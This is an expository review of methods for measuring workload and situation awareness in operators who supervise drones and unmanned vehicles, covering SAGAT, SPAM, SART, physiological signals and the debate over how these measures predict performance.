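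An embedded secondary task, such as timed replies in a chat window, makes this trade-off easier to accept. Operators of unmanned vehicles often have to answer messages anyway, so the task seems part of the job, and it takes visual attention, as monitoring the vehicles does. The two tasks still differ, because reading a message is mostly verbal and searching an image is mostly spatial. If the messages appear to come from a commander, the operator may also treat them as urgent, and her reply times then no longer measure her spare capacity.

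The frequency of messages also limits this measure. One message every two minutes gives only 15 response times in a half-hour mission and could miss a 40-second crisis. More frequent messages would catch it but would change the operator's job.

Responding to radio calls in the alarm study was a secondary task of the same kind. The calls and the alarms both relied on hearing, so missed calls could help to detect an alarm that overloaded the operator's hearing, but they would be a much weaker measure of the demands of the visual display.

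### Signals from the body

Sensors can record physiological measures throughout the mission without the operator having to answer questions. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records electrical activity in the brain through electrodes on the scalp. Near-infrared imaging shines light through the forehead to estimate how much oxygen the blood in the front of the brain carries. Heart rate variability is the variation in time between one heartbeat and the next. The table gives the usual direction of change in each signal as workload increases, but factors other than workload also affect all of them.

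| Signal | Usual change as mental load rises | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil size | Pupils widen | Brightness of the screen or room, emotion |
| Blinks | Fewer blinks when the load is visual | Tiredness, dry air, speaking |
| Heart rate variability | Falls | Physical activity, stress, breathing |
| EEG | More fast "beta" activity | Muscle and eye movements, drowsiness |
| Near-infrared imaging | More oxygenated blood at the front of the brain | Head movement, blood flow in the scalp |
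| Skin conductance | Rises with sweating | Stress, heat, movement |

When a threat circle appears on the map, the operator has more to do and may also fear losing a drone. Her palms sweat, which raises her skin conductance. Donmez and colleagues point out that this rise alone cannot show that workload has changed, because stress has the same effect. If the circle is bright red on a dark map, its light alone may also change her pupil size.

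Some of these complications could be informative. *Blink counts can differentiate between task type and load* (2017) suggests that blinks may help distinguish tasks that use different senses, which a single workload score cannot do. A system could then use blinks to determine whether to move information from the screen to a headset.

People also have different baselines. One operator's resting heart rate may be 60 beats a minute and another's 80, so researchers measure the change from each person's resting level. Matthews and colleagues note that researchers rarely make this correction for workload ratings, although people probably differ in how they rate even trivial tasks.

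A baseline does not remove every difference between people. Matthews and colleagues (2019) report that individuals vary widely in which signals respond most to mental demands. One operator's heart rhythm may change clearly while her pupils hardly react, and a colleague may show the opposite. This is a serious problem for software that would detect overload during a mission and, for example, hand one of the drones to someone else. Hunt and colleagues consider NASA-TLX unsuitable for such real-time use because people complete it afterwards. They list EEG, heart rate variability and pupil size among the signals researchers have tried with robot swarms.

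Software trained to classify workload in one group of operators may fail on a new operator. Its reported accuracy is hard to interpret unless the test included people who were not in the training data. The accuracy also needs to be compared with that of guessing, which would be right half the time if high and low workload were equally common.

Measures also differ in how quickly they respond. EEG can change within a fraction of a second, but blood flow in the brain takes several seconds to respond, and heart rate variability has to be calculated over many heartbeats. In a 40-second crisis, a measure averaged over a minute or more could show the overload only after the drone had entered the threat circle.

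### When the measures disagree

If ratings, secondary tasks and body signals all measured the same thing, they should rise and fall together. *The Psychometrics of Mental Workload* (Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 150 people who monitored a simulated unmanned ground vehicle. Across four scenarios, participants looked for threats, changes in the situation, or both. The researchers recorded EEG, heart activity, blood flow in the brain, blood oxygen and eye movements, and collected workload ratings.

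Several measures differed between scenarios, and the individual measures were reliable, but they detected different things. The length of time the eyes rested on one point and an index calculated from EEG could each distinguish doing one task from doing two. Several other measures could distinguish the two single tasks from each other but were less good at detecting the addition of a second task. The researchers found no general workload factor that would make all the measures vary together, and ratings were largely independent of physiological measures. Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and Barber (2014), in *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial*, also found separate factors, each tied to a single response system such as the heart or the eyes.

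Two measures can both respond to workload and yet hardly correlate with each other. Suppose a harder mission widens the average operator's pupils and lowers her heart rate variability. If the operators whose pupils widen most are not the ones whose heart rate variability falls most, the correlation across operators can be close to zero. A designer can still use either measure to compare two displays across a group. Using one to decide whether a particular operator is overloaded is much riskier, and Matthews and colleagues advise caution about judging individuals this way.

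Some of the measures agreed more closely when the researchers looked at how each person changed between low and high workload conditions. Changes in heart rate variability and in oxygen at the front of the brain formed a common factor, which the researchers interpreted as effort, but the measures as a whole were still far from agreeing.

Workload ratings and body signals sometimes conflict. The 2019 article describes four simulation studies of tasks including operating unmanned vehicles and controlling a nuclear power plant. Every increase in demands raised the ratings and affected at least one body signal, but the pattern of signals varied by task. In some cases, greater demands raised heart rate variability and reduced beta activity, changes usually interpreted as signs of lower workload.

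Poor measurement explains some of the disagreement between measures. Movement disturbs sensors, memory distorts ratings, and a test that asks people to respond to beeps may miss visual load. Matthews and colleagues doubt that better instruments would remove the disagreement entirely, because a person's impression of a task, the body's response to it and the way the person divides attention are different things. They propose that researchers either judge each measure by how well it predicts practical outcomes such as errors, or treat ratings as a measure of how people perceive themselves and study that in its own right.

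De Waard and Lewis-Evans argue for collecting several workload measures because they can disagree, and one would be enough if they all correlated. They are right that a high effort rating combined with steady performance can reveal an operator who is struggling to keep up. But a faulty sensor will also disagree with the other measures, so their argument could be used to excuse any result. Researchers should therefore state in advance what each measure ought to detect. For example, if a new display is supposed to reduce visual search, operators should respond faster to a visual secondary task, but there is less reason to expect a change in their responses to beeps. The table compares the options for a study of this kind.

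| Measure | What it detects | When | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | Demand, effort and frustration as the operator remembers them | Usually after a mission | A few minutes and no special equipment | Short peaks, effort she is unaware of |
| Single rating | Changes from one episode to the next | At each pause | A few seconds, plus an interruption | The source of the load |
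| Separate secondary task | Spare capacity of the kind the task uses | At each signal | Practice, programming and possible harm to the main task | Load on other senses or skills |
| Embedded secondary task | Spare capacity during realistic work | At each message or call | Careful scripting of the messages | Events between messages |
| Physiological signals | Bodily responses to demand | Throughout the mission, with some delay | Sensors, a resting baseline and specialist analysis | Whether load, stress, light or movement caused the change |

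## How is situation awareness measured, and what does each measure miss?

Researchers can check an operator's beliefs about the drones against the simulator's records, but they have no such record of her workload. If she thinks the harbour drone has a clear route, for example, they can see whether a threat circle lies across it. The most thoroughly tested way to measure situation awareness (SA) is therefore to ask operators questions that have correct answers. Researchers also collect ratings from operators or observers, plant problems in the mission to see who notices them, and track operators' eye movements.

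Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, counted 38 different tools in 14 earlier reviews, which together covered at least 477 studies. For most of the tools, they found little evidence that the tool measures SA or gives consistent results. Much of the evidence that does exist concerns one tool, SAGAT.

### SAGAT: freezing the simulation

Mica Endsley devised the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) in the late 1980s. It tests what operators know at moments they cannot predict.

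The researcher starts from the operator's goals and works down to the facts the operator needs. One goal is to keep the drones away from threats. To do this, the operator must decide whether a drone needs a new route, so she needs to know where the circles are, which routes cross them and how much time each drone has left. The researcher turns these facts into questions. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* lists Endsley's requirements for such questions. Each should be relevant and clear, and it should be easy to decide whether an answer is right.

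During the mission, the simulation stops without warning and the displays go blank. The operator then answers questions at all three levels of SA, such as:

- Perception: mark the position of each drone on this empty map.
- Comprehension: which drones are on routes that cross a threat area?
- Projection: if you do nothing, which drone will enter a threat area first?

The displays then come back and the mission continues. Afterwards, the researcher compares the operator's answers with the state of the simulation when it froze, allowing some margin of error for positions on the map.

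Moens and colleagues recommend at least two or three freezes per mission, at random times three to six minutes apart, with none in the first three minutes. Each freeze should last no more than two minutes and include about 10 to 15 questions, and participants should have three to five practice trials first. In a half-hour drone mission, four freezes with ten questions each would produce 40 answers and lengthen the session by at most eight minutes.

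Researchers should also avoid combining the three levels into one score. Suppose operators with a new map answer 90 per cent of the perception questions correctly but only 50 per cent of the projection questions, while operators with the old map get 70 per cent of both. With equal numbers of each question, both groups average 70 per cent, even though operators with the new map are worse at anticipating problems.

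Scoring against the true state also doesn't show whether an operator was wrong because the display was wrong. In *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995), a collection of conference papers, Charles Billings takes up Richard Pew's distinction between ideal SA, which matches the real situation perfectly; attainable SA, the best anyone could manage with the information available; and actual SA. If the harbour drone's position reaches the map 20 seconds late, an operator who remembers the map perfectly will still put the drone in the wrong place, and the designer needs to fix the data link. If the map is accurate and she still misplaces the drone, she needs a clearer display or more training.

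### Does freezing distort the answers?

SAGAT blanks the displays, so the operator has to answer from memory. This may underestimate her SA, because for some facts she only needs to know where to look. In *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance in En Route Air Traffic*, Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) explain that a controller doesn't need to memorise an aircraft's call sign but must be able to find it when she has to call the aircraft. They note that controllers sometimes do surprisingly badly on SAGAT questions about information that is normally in front of them.

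Endsley's later meta-analysis found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory, which eases the worry that SAGAT simply rewards people with good memories. When researchers choose the questions, they still have to decide whether an operator should be expected to remember facts she can read off the screen at any time.

A freeze also interrupts the mission, and the questions may change what the operator pays attention to. As Moens and colleagues report, Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued in 1995 that the questions can act as cues that influence what people recall and consider relevant. An operator who has just answered three questions about threat circles may watch the circles more closely for the rest of the mission. Asking about many different topics makes this less likely. Comparing missions with and without freezes can show whether freezing affects the number of vans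 she finds, but not whether it affects her SA, because the missions without freezes have no SAGAT score. Planting the same problem in both kinds of mission would partly check for this effect on SA.

### SPAM: asking while the task runs

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and colleagues devised, leaves the mission running and the displays visible. The operator sees a message that a question is waiting. Suppose she is searching an image for a van and accepts the question 12 seconds later. She must say which drone will reach a threat area first. She has been monitoring the harbour drone, so she glances at the map and answers correctly in three seconds. An operator who had lost track would have to compare all four routes and might need ten seconds.

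Researchers treat the 12-second wait as a sign of workload and the three-second answer as a sign of situation awareness. They also check that the answer is correct, because a quick wrong answer isn't evidence of awareness.

Durso and colleagues used both SPAM and SAGAT with 12 air traffic control instructors, who handled simulated traffic in 30-minute scenarios. For SPAM, an experimenter rang the controller's telephone line, read out a question and timed the answer. For SAGAT, a laptop beeped, the simulation froze, and the controller turned away from the radar screen to answer one question. Each scenario had six questions. Three were about the present, such as which of two aircraft was lower, and three were about the future, such as whether two aircraft would come into conflict.

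Each question had two possible answers. Someone who guessed every time would have about an 11 per cent chance of getting at least five of the six right, so the number of correct answers is weak evidence about an individual controller. Answer times can distinguish between people who answer every question correctly, which is an advantage of SPAM when there is time for only a few questions.

Questions about the future are particularly useful for telling skilled people apart. In earlier chess research by Durso's group, understanding of the current position separated good players from novices, but it took questions about how the game would develop to separate masters from intermediate players.

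SPAM lets the operator postpone a question until she is less busy, which Endsley argues biases the sample. If three threats appear together, she may accept the question only after dealing with them, so the researcher never finds out how much she had lost track of in the meantime. SPAM scores also correlate with workload in some studies, even though measuring the waiting time separately is supposed to remove workload's influence.

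Response times are also hard to interpret when the displays stay visible. If a new map draws threatened routes in red, a visitor who has just walked into the room could answer a question about them in two seconds. A fast answer shows that the information is easy to find, but the operator may not have known about the threat before she was asked. Researchers could estimate how much the display speeds up answers by timing people who have not been following the mission.

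### How well do the questions detect differences?

Endsley compared the methods across 243 studies in a meta-analysis published online in 2019 and in print in 2021. She calculated each method's sensitivity as the percentage of studies in which it detected an expected difference in SA, for example between two displays or between novices and experts. The table gives the results, including those for real-time probes, which are questions asked during the task without SPAM's full procedure.

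| Method | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| SAGAT, all 152 studies | 85.5% |
| SAGAT, the 64 studies that used it as intended | 94% |
| Real-time probes | 73% |
| SPAM | 64% |

The 94 per cent figure covers only studies that froze the scenario, analysed the answers by question or by SA level, and had enough participants. The two SAGAT figures imply a sensitivity of about 80 per cent for the other 88 studies, some of which asked questions only at the end or used only one or two freezes. Procedure therefore seems to matter, although studies with too few participants would miss differences whatever their procedure. Moens and colleagues report no similar filter for SPAM, so it is fairer to compare SPAM's 64 per cent with SAGAT's 85.5 per cent.

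Sensitivity in this sense is a count of successes and does not show how large the differences were. It also depends on whether researchers were right to expect a difference. If a new display did not change SA, a measure that correctly found no change would count as a failure. Studies that found no difference may also be less likely to be published, which would inflate all the percentages.

How Endsley scored the studies could matter too. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) points out that, in the part of her meta-analysis about predicting performance, she gave a paper full marks if at least one of its correlations was significant. If she scored sensitivity by a similar rule, SAGAT had an advantage, because analysing ten independent questions separately gives about a 40 per cent chance of at least one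 false positive, compared with 5 per cent for a single test of the average SPAM answer time.

Endsley also looked at whether the questions disturbed the task. None of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT found that it harmed performance or increased workload, whereas 6 of 15 SPAM studies found some harm. SAGAT stops the whole mission, so no new threats appear during the questions, while an operator who answers a SPAM question has to keep supervising the drones. However, Moens and colleagues mention a study of construction work in which SPAM was less intrusive, and participants in some other studies complained about the freezes.

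Moens and colleagues found that the case for SAGAT's validity comes entirely from two reviews by Endsley, who devised SAGAT and so has an interest in finding it valid. They are reassured that those reviews summarise more than 200 studies by many different researchers, and they conclude that SAGAT is the current gold standard. They also acknowledge that researchers often judge other tools by their agreement with SAGAT or with Endsley's three-level model, which favours her method.

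*Measuring situation awareness in health care providers* assessed 15 instruments, including SAGAT, and recommended none as the most suitable, because none had high-quality evidence that its content covered SA properly. It could not pool the five studies of SAGAT because each used different questions.

The two conclusions are compatible because SAGAT is a procedure for building tests. The procedure has a good record, but each new set of questions is a new test, and a researcher who writes poor questions about drones cannot rely on the 94 per cent figure. Moens and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish their questions so that others can judge and reuse them.

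### SART: asking operators to rate themselves

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) avoids writing new questions for each task. In its short form, the operator gives three ratings from 1 to 7: how much the situation demanded of her attention (demand), how much attention she had to give (supply), and how well she understood what was happening (understanding). The score is

SA = understanding − (demand − supply).

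Suppose an operator rates a busy mission 5 for understanding, 6 for demand and 4 for supply. Her SART score, understanding − (demand − supply), is 5 − (6 − 4) = 3. She then rates a quiet mission 4 for understanding, 2 for demand and 4 for supply, which gives 4 − (2 − 4) = 6. Her score rises even though she reports understanding less, because the formula subtracts demand, which overlaps with workload.

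Ratings also leave out anything the operator does not know she missed. If she never saw the threat circle, she has no reason to lower her rating for understanding. The mission's result may also influence her rating. She may rate herself highly because every drone came back, even though the harbour drone escaped the threat by luck.

Most studies that compared SART with SAGAT or SPAM found no significant correlation. Moens and colleagues report Endsley's explanation that self-ratings mostly reflect confidence and workload. Another tool, QUASA, allows a more direct test because it asks people factual questions and how sure they are of their answers. In one study, people with higher SART scores were more confident in their QUASA answers but less accurate. This result fits Endsley's explanation, but one study is not enough to establish that SART scores and accuracy generally move in opposite directions.

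Confidence is still worth measuring alongside knowledge, because operators who are wrong are more likely to check the map again if they have doubts. A questionnaire can also cover the elements of SA that matter in a particular job. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, developed one around the elements that controllers identified as important. This makes the answers more informative for a designer, but controllers still cannot report what they failed to notice.

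### Planting a problem

A researcher can measure situation awareness without asking questions by building a problem into the mission and waiting for the operator to react. For example, the researcher secretly sends one drone towards the wrong car park and times how long the operator takes to correct it. If she corrects it within five seconds, she must have noticed the problem without a question to prompt her.

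Durso and colleagues planted five errors in each of two scenarios. Confederates playing pilots used cue sheets to know when to read back an instruction incorrectly or fly at the wrong altitude. In a team scenario, a confederate controller entered an incorrect route to Kansas City. The errors came at least a minute apart, and none occurred in the first or last two minutes. Observers timed how long participants took to correct each error. The researchers still had to drop one error from each scenario because of problems with timing and data collection.

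A quick correction is good evidence of awareness, but a slow one is as ambiguous as a slow response to a threat area in RESCHU. Each event also tests only one piece of knowledge, and operators who notice several odd errors may start looking for more. Using a few varied events avoids this problem but produces little data.

Planted events also come close to measuring performance. An operator may notice the wrong turn but not know how to correct it, so poor skill looks like poor awareness. As in the second lunar experiment, researchers cannot use such a measure to explain the performance it is part of.

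### Observers and eye movements

An expert observer can rate the operator's behaviour, for example by scoring from 1 to 5 how consistently she checks the other drones after finishing with an image. The observer may know about things that she does not, such as a threat that has just appeared. But the observer can see only whether she looked or acted, not whether she understood what was on the map.

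Most observer ratings come from health care, where they often cover communication and teamwork as well as SA. Moens and colleagues found that in several of these tools, observers agreed less about SA than about the other skills, probably because people cannot observe SA directly. There is little evidence from outside health care, but one study of 14 people in an infantry setting found that ratings from a system called SABARS agreed with SAGAT scores.

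Eye tracking shows more precisely where the operator looks. If she has not looked at the threat circle since it appeared, she is unlikely to know about it. Even if she has looked at it, she may have been thinking about the van, or seen the circle without connecting it to the harbour drone's route. Eye tracking therefore mainly measures perception, the lowest level of SA, and is better evidence that she missed something than that she understood it.

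*Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, reviewed studies that compared physiological signals with direct measures of SA. Moens and colleagues report that, of the ten that compared eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant, four found a significant correlation with at least one eye measure. The positive results came from measures such as how often and how long people looked at something, not from blink rate or pupil size. This is a weak record, given that each study could try several eye measures. Part of the reason may be that SAGAT also tests comprehension and projection, so it should agree only partly with eye tracking.

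In three studies, EEG signals correlated with answers to questions about the situation. EEG is therefore promising as a continuous measure of situation awareness, but three studies are too few to show that it would work with a new operator or a different task.

### Short trials, field tests and teams

SAGAT suits simulations long enough for several unpredictable freezes. Under the recommended timings, Crandall and Cummings's eight-minute maze missions would have had room for only two freezes, the second in the last two minutes. In trials this short, a researcher could ask one or two SPAM questions or plant a single event, and repeat the trial with different questions to collect enough data. The researcher could also stop each trial at a random moment and ask SAGAT questions, but each participant would have to complete many short trials and should not be able to guess when the stop will come.

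Freezing the task is rarely possible in the field. A remote driver cannot stop the surrounding traffic to answer ten questions, and a real drone keeps flying or uses up its battery while it hovers. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Mantua, 2023) notes that good SA is a common requirement for systems under test, yet testers have no standard way to measure it.

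SPAM is the most practical way to test knowledge in the field, especially if the questions resemble normal work. For example, a colleague playing the commander could ask over the radio which drone will reach the harbour first. Because the questions take attention, testers should not ask them at dangerous moments, so SPAM will miss some of the times when SA matters most. Testers can plant events only if missing one would do no harm. Eye trackers work less reliably in changing light. Observers can fill some of the gaps by rating recordings afterwards. SART is easy to add at the end and records how confident the operators felt.

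With teams, the researcher has to decide what each member needs to know. Suppose one operator watches the threats and another searches the camera images. Both need to know that the harbour drone is in danger, because one must reroute it and the other is about to lose its video. Only the camera operator needs to know how many vans are in the picture. Researchers distinguish team SA, the combined awareness of all members, from shared SA, the awareness that members have in common.

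SAGAT can measure both individual and shared awareness in a team if all the members answer at the same freeze. Some studies simply add up the individual scores, which can hide whether the members know the same things. If two operators each answer five of ten questions correctly, the total is ten whether they know the same five facts or all ten between them. The researcher should therefore list in advance which facts both operators need and score those separately. Observers are more useful with teams than with a lone operator, because they can hear whether the person who sees a threat tells the person who needs to know.

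## Do workload and situation awareness predict performance?

Designers usually measure workload and situation awareness (SA) to predict something else, such as whether the operator will lose a drone. Neither measure reliably predicts such outcomes. Workload has little visible effect on performance until the operator nears her limit. People with higher SA scores tend to perform better, but the average correlation is weak, and researchers dispute how weak.

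### Spare capacity, overload and boredom

Many researchers picture performance as a curve plotted against task demands. Vogl, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for a Measurement of Incremental Workload*, trace this curve to Meister in 1976. Suppose the operator starts with two drones. She finds nearly every van and has idle time. With four, she checks the map more often and stops pausing between images, so she still finds nearly every van. Her workload has risen, but her performance hasn't changed because she had spare capacity. With six, she has no more effort to give. Images wait in a queue, she overlooks threats, and each extra drone makes her results worse. With ten, she is so far behind that trying harder makes no difference.

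The mission score shows an operator's rising workload only once that workload is high enough to reduce performance. Vogl and colleagues note that bodily signals may show it earlier, while the operator is still coping.

In 1996 de Waard extended the curve to cover jobs with too little to do. If an operator supervises one drone and has to act only every twenty minutes, her attention may drift, and she may be slow to notice a threat. One explanation, from Young and Stanton, is that a person's available capacity shrinks when there is little to do. Even a small task then takes up a large share of that capacity, so workload is high although the task load is low.

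| Demand | Performance | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Poor, because attention drifts | High relative to a shrunken capacity |
| Moderate | Good | Low |
| High but manageable | Good, because she tries harder | Rising |
| Beyond her capacity | Falling | At its maximum |
| Far beyond her capacity | Poor whatever she does | At its maximum |

High workload can therefore accompany good, falling or poor performance. A researcher who compares three drones with four might conclude that workload does not matter, while one who compares four with eight might conclude that it matters a lot, and both could be right for the range they tested.

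The low end of the curve has weaker support than the rest. Vogl and colleagues trace it to a 1908 experiment by Yerkes and Dodson, in which mice learned a habit best when the electric shocks were of medium strength. Later researchers extended this result from learning to performance, and from shocks to stress, motivation and task demand. Mice avoiding shocks are very different from a bored drone operator, and nobody has established how low workload must be before performance suffers. The curve is also easy to fit to results afterwards, because it allows performance to rise, stay level or fall as demand increases. A researcher therefore needs to say beforehand which part of the curve a mission should fall on.

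Performance can also stay flat because extra effort does not help. Norman and Bobrow (1975) distinguished between resource-limited tasks, which people do better by trying harder, and data-limited tasks, in which the quality of the information limits performance. Searching a sharp image for a van is mostly resource-limited. If the image is too blurred to tell a van from a lorry, looking harder will not help the operator. Her workload rises and her accuracy stays the same, as also happens when she has spare capacity, but here she needs a better camera to improve her accuracy.

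### When effort and results part

Even below the limit, workload ratings and performance do not always move together. Wickens and Yeh (1988), in *Dissociation of performance and subjective measures of workload*, explain this by what each measure depends on. Performance depends on how much mental effort people invest, how efficiently they use it, and how far their tasks compete for the same mental resources. Ratings depend mainly on the total effort and on the load on working memory, which holds the information a person is using at the moment. Wickens and Yeh expect the two measures to part in three conditions:

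- People try harder at a task that rewards effort, so they do better but feel more loaded.
- People have to divide working memory between several tasks or display elements, which raises ratings more than it harms performance.
- Two tasks compete for the same resources, which harms performance more than the ratings suggest.

The theory is based partly on the idea that people can report only what passes through working memory. Two tasks that both need spatial thinking may slow each other down without the operator noticing why.

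Yeh and Wickens (1984), in *The Dissociation of Subjective Measures of Mental Workload and Performance*, tested an earlier version of the theory in three experiments. Participants used a joystick to keep a moving cursor on target, searched their memory for items they had just learned, or did both at once. Yeh and Wickens made the tasks harder in several ways, such as making the cursor move faster or giving people two tasks at once.

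In the clearest result, participants did better on an easy tracking task combined with an easy memory task than on a single hard tracking task, yet they rated the combination as more work. Yeh and Wickens attribute this to the mental effort of coordinating two tasks. A designer might similarly have to choose whether to give the drone operator one difficult camera feed or two simple jobs. If the designer went by workload ratings, the operator might get the difficult feed and find fewer vans.

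Workload also did not reliably predict performance when participants put in extra effort. In some trials, they had to track more precisely to reduce an unpleasant tone. They performed better with the tone than without it, but rated their workload higher. When the researchers demanded still more precision, some participants improved further and others got worse, but both groups reported a higher workload.

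Similarly, a display that predicted the cursor's movement improved tracking considerably, but the ratings understated the benefit, probably because participants had a second object to watch. This discrepancy largely disappeared when the researchers built the extra information into the cursor itself.

The tasks mostly interfered with each other as expected. Tracking a cursor is a spatial task, so it interfered more with a spatial memory task than with a verbal one. Participants' ratings were less sensitive to this difference than their performance was.

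Yeh and Wickens had predicted that ratings would respond more to the demands of perceiving and thinking than to those of making a response, such as moving the joystick. Only one comparison supported this prediction, and others went the opposite way. They did not include it among the three conditions they listed in 1988.

Their statistical test was also looser than their definition. They defined a dissociation as a case in which people do better with one arrangement but find it harder, but they tested whether two changes to a task affected performance and ratings in different proportions. A result could therefore count as a dissociation even if performance and ratings both got worse. The results also depended on how the researchers converted tracking errors, reaction times and ratings into common units. They tried three methods, and the difference between verbal and spatial memory tasks was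 significant with only one. The comparison of one hard task with two easy ones is more convincing. All four versions in the second experiment were significant with every method, and each version in the other two experiments was significant with at least one.

These results come from short laboratory tasks, so they do not justify ignoring ratings when performance is good. An operator who performs well for ten minutes by trying very hard may not be able to sustain that effort for an eight-hour shift.

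### Association, insensitivity and dissociation

Vogl and colleagues describe a way to sort these patterns that Hancock and Matthews proposed in 2019. As a task gets more demanding, performance, ratings and bodily signals can each indicate higher workload, lower workload or no change, which gives 27 possible combinations (3 × 3 × 3). Measures that agree show an association, measures that contradict each other show a dissociation, and a measure that does not change is insensitive. The table gives an example of each when the number of threats on the operator's map doubles.

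| Pattern | What happens | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Association | She misses more threats and rates her workload higher | The threats exceed her capacity |
| Insensitivity | She misses no more threats but rates her workload higher | She is using up spare capacity |
| Dissociation | She misses more threats but rates her workload lower | She has stopped trying to watch every drone |

The patterns are harder to interpret when all three kinds of measure are used. In an example from Vogl and colleagues, performance stays the same, bodily activity falls and ratings rise, so a majority vote would not help because no two measures agree.

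Vogl and colleagues suggest using such patterns to work out where on the curve an operator is. For example, if her performance is steady but her ratings and bodily signals are rising, she may be close to the point where performance starts to fall. That warning could give a supervisor time to take a drone away from her. Matthews and colleagues advise caution about judging individuals, so the method would need testing on people whose limits the researchers had already found by adding drones until performance fell.

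### Swarms that change size

In experiments by Hunt and colleagues, people watched short clips of drone swarms and named the colour of the drone that vanished. When swarm size changed slightly, their ratings changed but their accuracy hardly did, whereas larger changes in swarm size affected accuracy but not ratings.

Sixteen people took part in the first study and 18 in the second, all online. In the first study, swarms had between 4 and 20 drones, and the size either stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. In the second, swarms had between 8 and 24 drones, and the size changed by up to 16. The researchers compared clips that followed a change in size with clips of the same swarm size that followed no change. For example, a swarm of 16 drones could follow one of 8, 16 or 24, and any difference in the results would come from what people had just watched.

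When the number of drones changed by two or four, workload ratings were higher after a decrease, but accuracy showed no pattern. When it changed by eight, accuracy fell after every increase and rose after every decrease, and the differences in ratings disappeared. The accuracy pattern seemed to persist with changes of 12. A researcher would have needed both measures to detect the loss of accuracy after a large increase and the workload that seemed to linger after a small decrease.

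These trends are modest, and Hunt and colleagues graph them but report no significance tests. In the second study, each participant saw each change of eight drones, such as from 8 to 16, three times, which gives 54 answers per change. If about half of the answers were correct, the standard error would be roughly seven percentage points, so small differences could easily be due to chance. The accuracy results went in the same direction for all six changes of eight drones, but the researchers had not predicted this pattern, and some of the comparisons share a baseline.

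The researchers predicted that larger jumps would move workload ratings further from the baseline, but the ratings moved closer to it. They still count this as support for their hypothesis, arguing that a large jump "shocks" people and resets their workload. That may be true, but it is a new explanation that needs its own test. Participants' comments complicate it further, since many described large jumps, especially increases, as surprising or panic-inducing, yet gave close to normal ratings after those clips. Perhaps a seven-point workload scale does not capture a moment of surprise, or the surprise had passed by the end of the clip.

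Hunt and colleagues suggest that designers could add drones gradually and use larger changes to clear leftover workload. A large decrease might be worth trying, but a large increase seems a poor choice because accuracy fell after every increase of eight drones. The task also covered only a small part of supervision, since participants could not give the drones instructions, and the researchers note that software could do most of this monitoring.

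### How closely awareness and performance correlate

Bakdash (2021) and five co-authors combined 678 results from 77 papers, covering ten measures of SA, and found a mean correlation of 0.26 between SA and performance. A correlation of 0 means that SA scores and performance have no linear relationship, and 1 means that they have a perfect positive one.

A correlation of 0.26 means that SA and performance share about 7 per cent of their variance (0.26²). If operators found an average of 12 vans with a standard deviation of three, predicting 12 for everyone would typically be wrong by about 3.0 vans. Using each operator's SA score would reduce that error only to about 2.9. If the scores are normally distributed, an operator in the top half for SA has about a 58 per cent chance of being in the top half for performance, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated.

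This average correlation is too weak for deciding whether a particular operator is fit to supervise a mission. Individual correlations also vary widely, and could plausibly lie between −0.15 and 0.60. At 0.60, SA and performance share 36 per cent of their variance, which would be very useful, but at −0.15 people with better SA scores do slightly worse. A designer who has not tested the relationship in a similar task cannot assume that it is close to the average.

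Bakdash and colleagues conclude that improving SA may not meaningfully improve performance, and that major theories of SA may need revision. The first conclusion is a fair warning to designers who treat a better SA score as proof of a better system. The second depends on what the theories predict. Endsley's theory links SA to performance only probabilistically, so a weak average correlation does not contradict it unless the theory also specifies how strong the link should be. Leaving the strength unspecified is also a problem, because almost any positive result would then be consistent with the theory.

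### The dispute over which results to count

Endsley reached a more favourable conclusion in the same meta-analysis that compared the sensitivity of SAGAT and SPAM. Her mean correlations with performance were 0.46 for SAGAT, 0.41 for SPAM and 0.53 for questions asked at the end of a trial. Bakdash and colleagues argued in 2020 that these figures are too high because of how she selected the results.

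Many papers report several correlations between SA and performance. For each paper, Endsley averaged only the positive correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so. Her reason was that "Not all SA is relevant to all performance measures", so she asked whether any SA measure in a study predicted any performance measure. This is reasonable up to a point. Knowing where the harbour drone is should help the operator reroute it, but there is no reason it should help her recognise a van. Averaging the correlations for both tasks would understate how well this knowledge predicts rerouting.

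Significance does not show which correlations are relevant, because it depends on the size of the correlation, the number of participants and luck. The papers that Bakdash and colleagues re-examined had a median of 24 participants. With 24 participants, a correlation must reach about 0.34 to be significant in the one-tailed test Endsley used, and about 0.27 to count as nearly significant. Smaller correlations are excluded, so the average of the rest cannot be below about 0.27 even if the true correlation is zero.

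For example, suppose the true correlation is 0.29 and five studies of 24 people each find 0.05, 0.20, 0.29, 0.38 and 0.53. Their mean is 0.29, the true value. Removing every result below 0.27 leaves the last three, with a mean of 0.40. The results differ only by chance, and the mean rises because the filter removes the underestimates but keeps the overestimates.

Bakdash and colleagues estimated how much Endsley's selection of results affected her analysis of whether situation awareness predicts performance. They returned to 38 of the 46 papers in that analysis and found 241 correlations, of which only 117 were positive and significant. The mean correlation was 0.46 with Endsley's selection and 0.29 with all the results, which reduces the shared variance from about 21 per cent to 8 per cent. About 92 per cent of the individual correlations were below Endsley's mean.

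Endsley's rule of giving a paper full marks for one significant correlation has a similar fault. A paper can get full marks even if most of its results are not significant, and its chance of doing so rises with the number of tests. If the true correlation is 0.29, one test with 24 people has about a 41 per cent chance of being significant. With three independent tests, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79 per cent.

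Bakdash and colleagues are right about the statistics. Endsley's explanation for her selection is a good reason to choose relevant pairs of measures, but researchers have to choose them before seeing the results. They could ask experts which SA questions bear on which decisions, without showing them the correlations, and then average the correlations for only those pairs. The result might be higher than 0.29, because the average of all the results probably includes pairs that nobody should expect to correlate, but it could also be about the same. Neither side's figure directly measures how well knowing a fact predicts a decision that depends on it.

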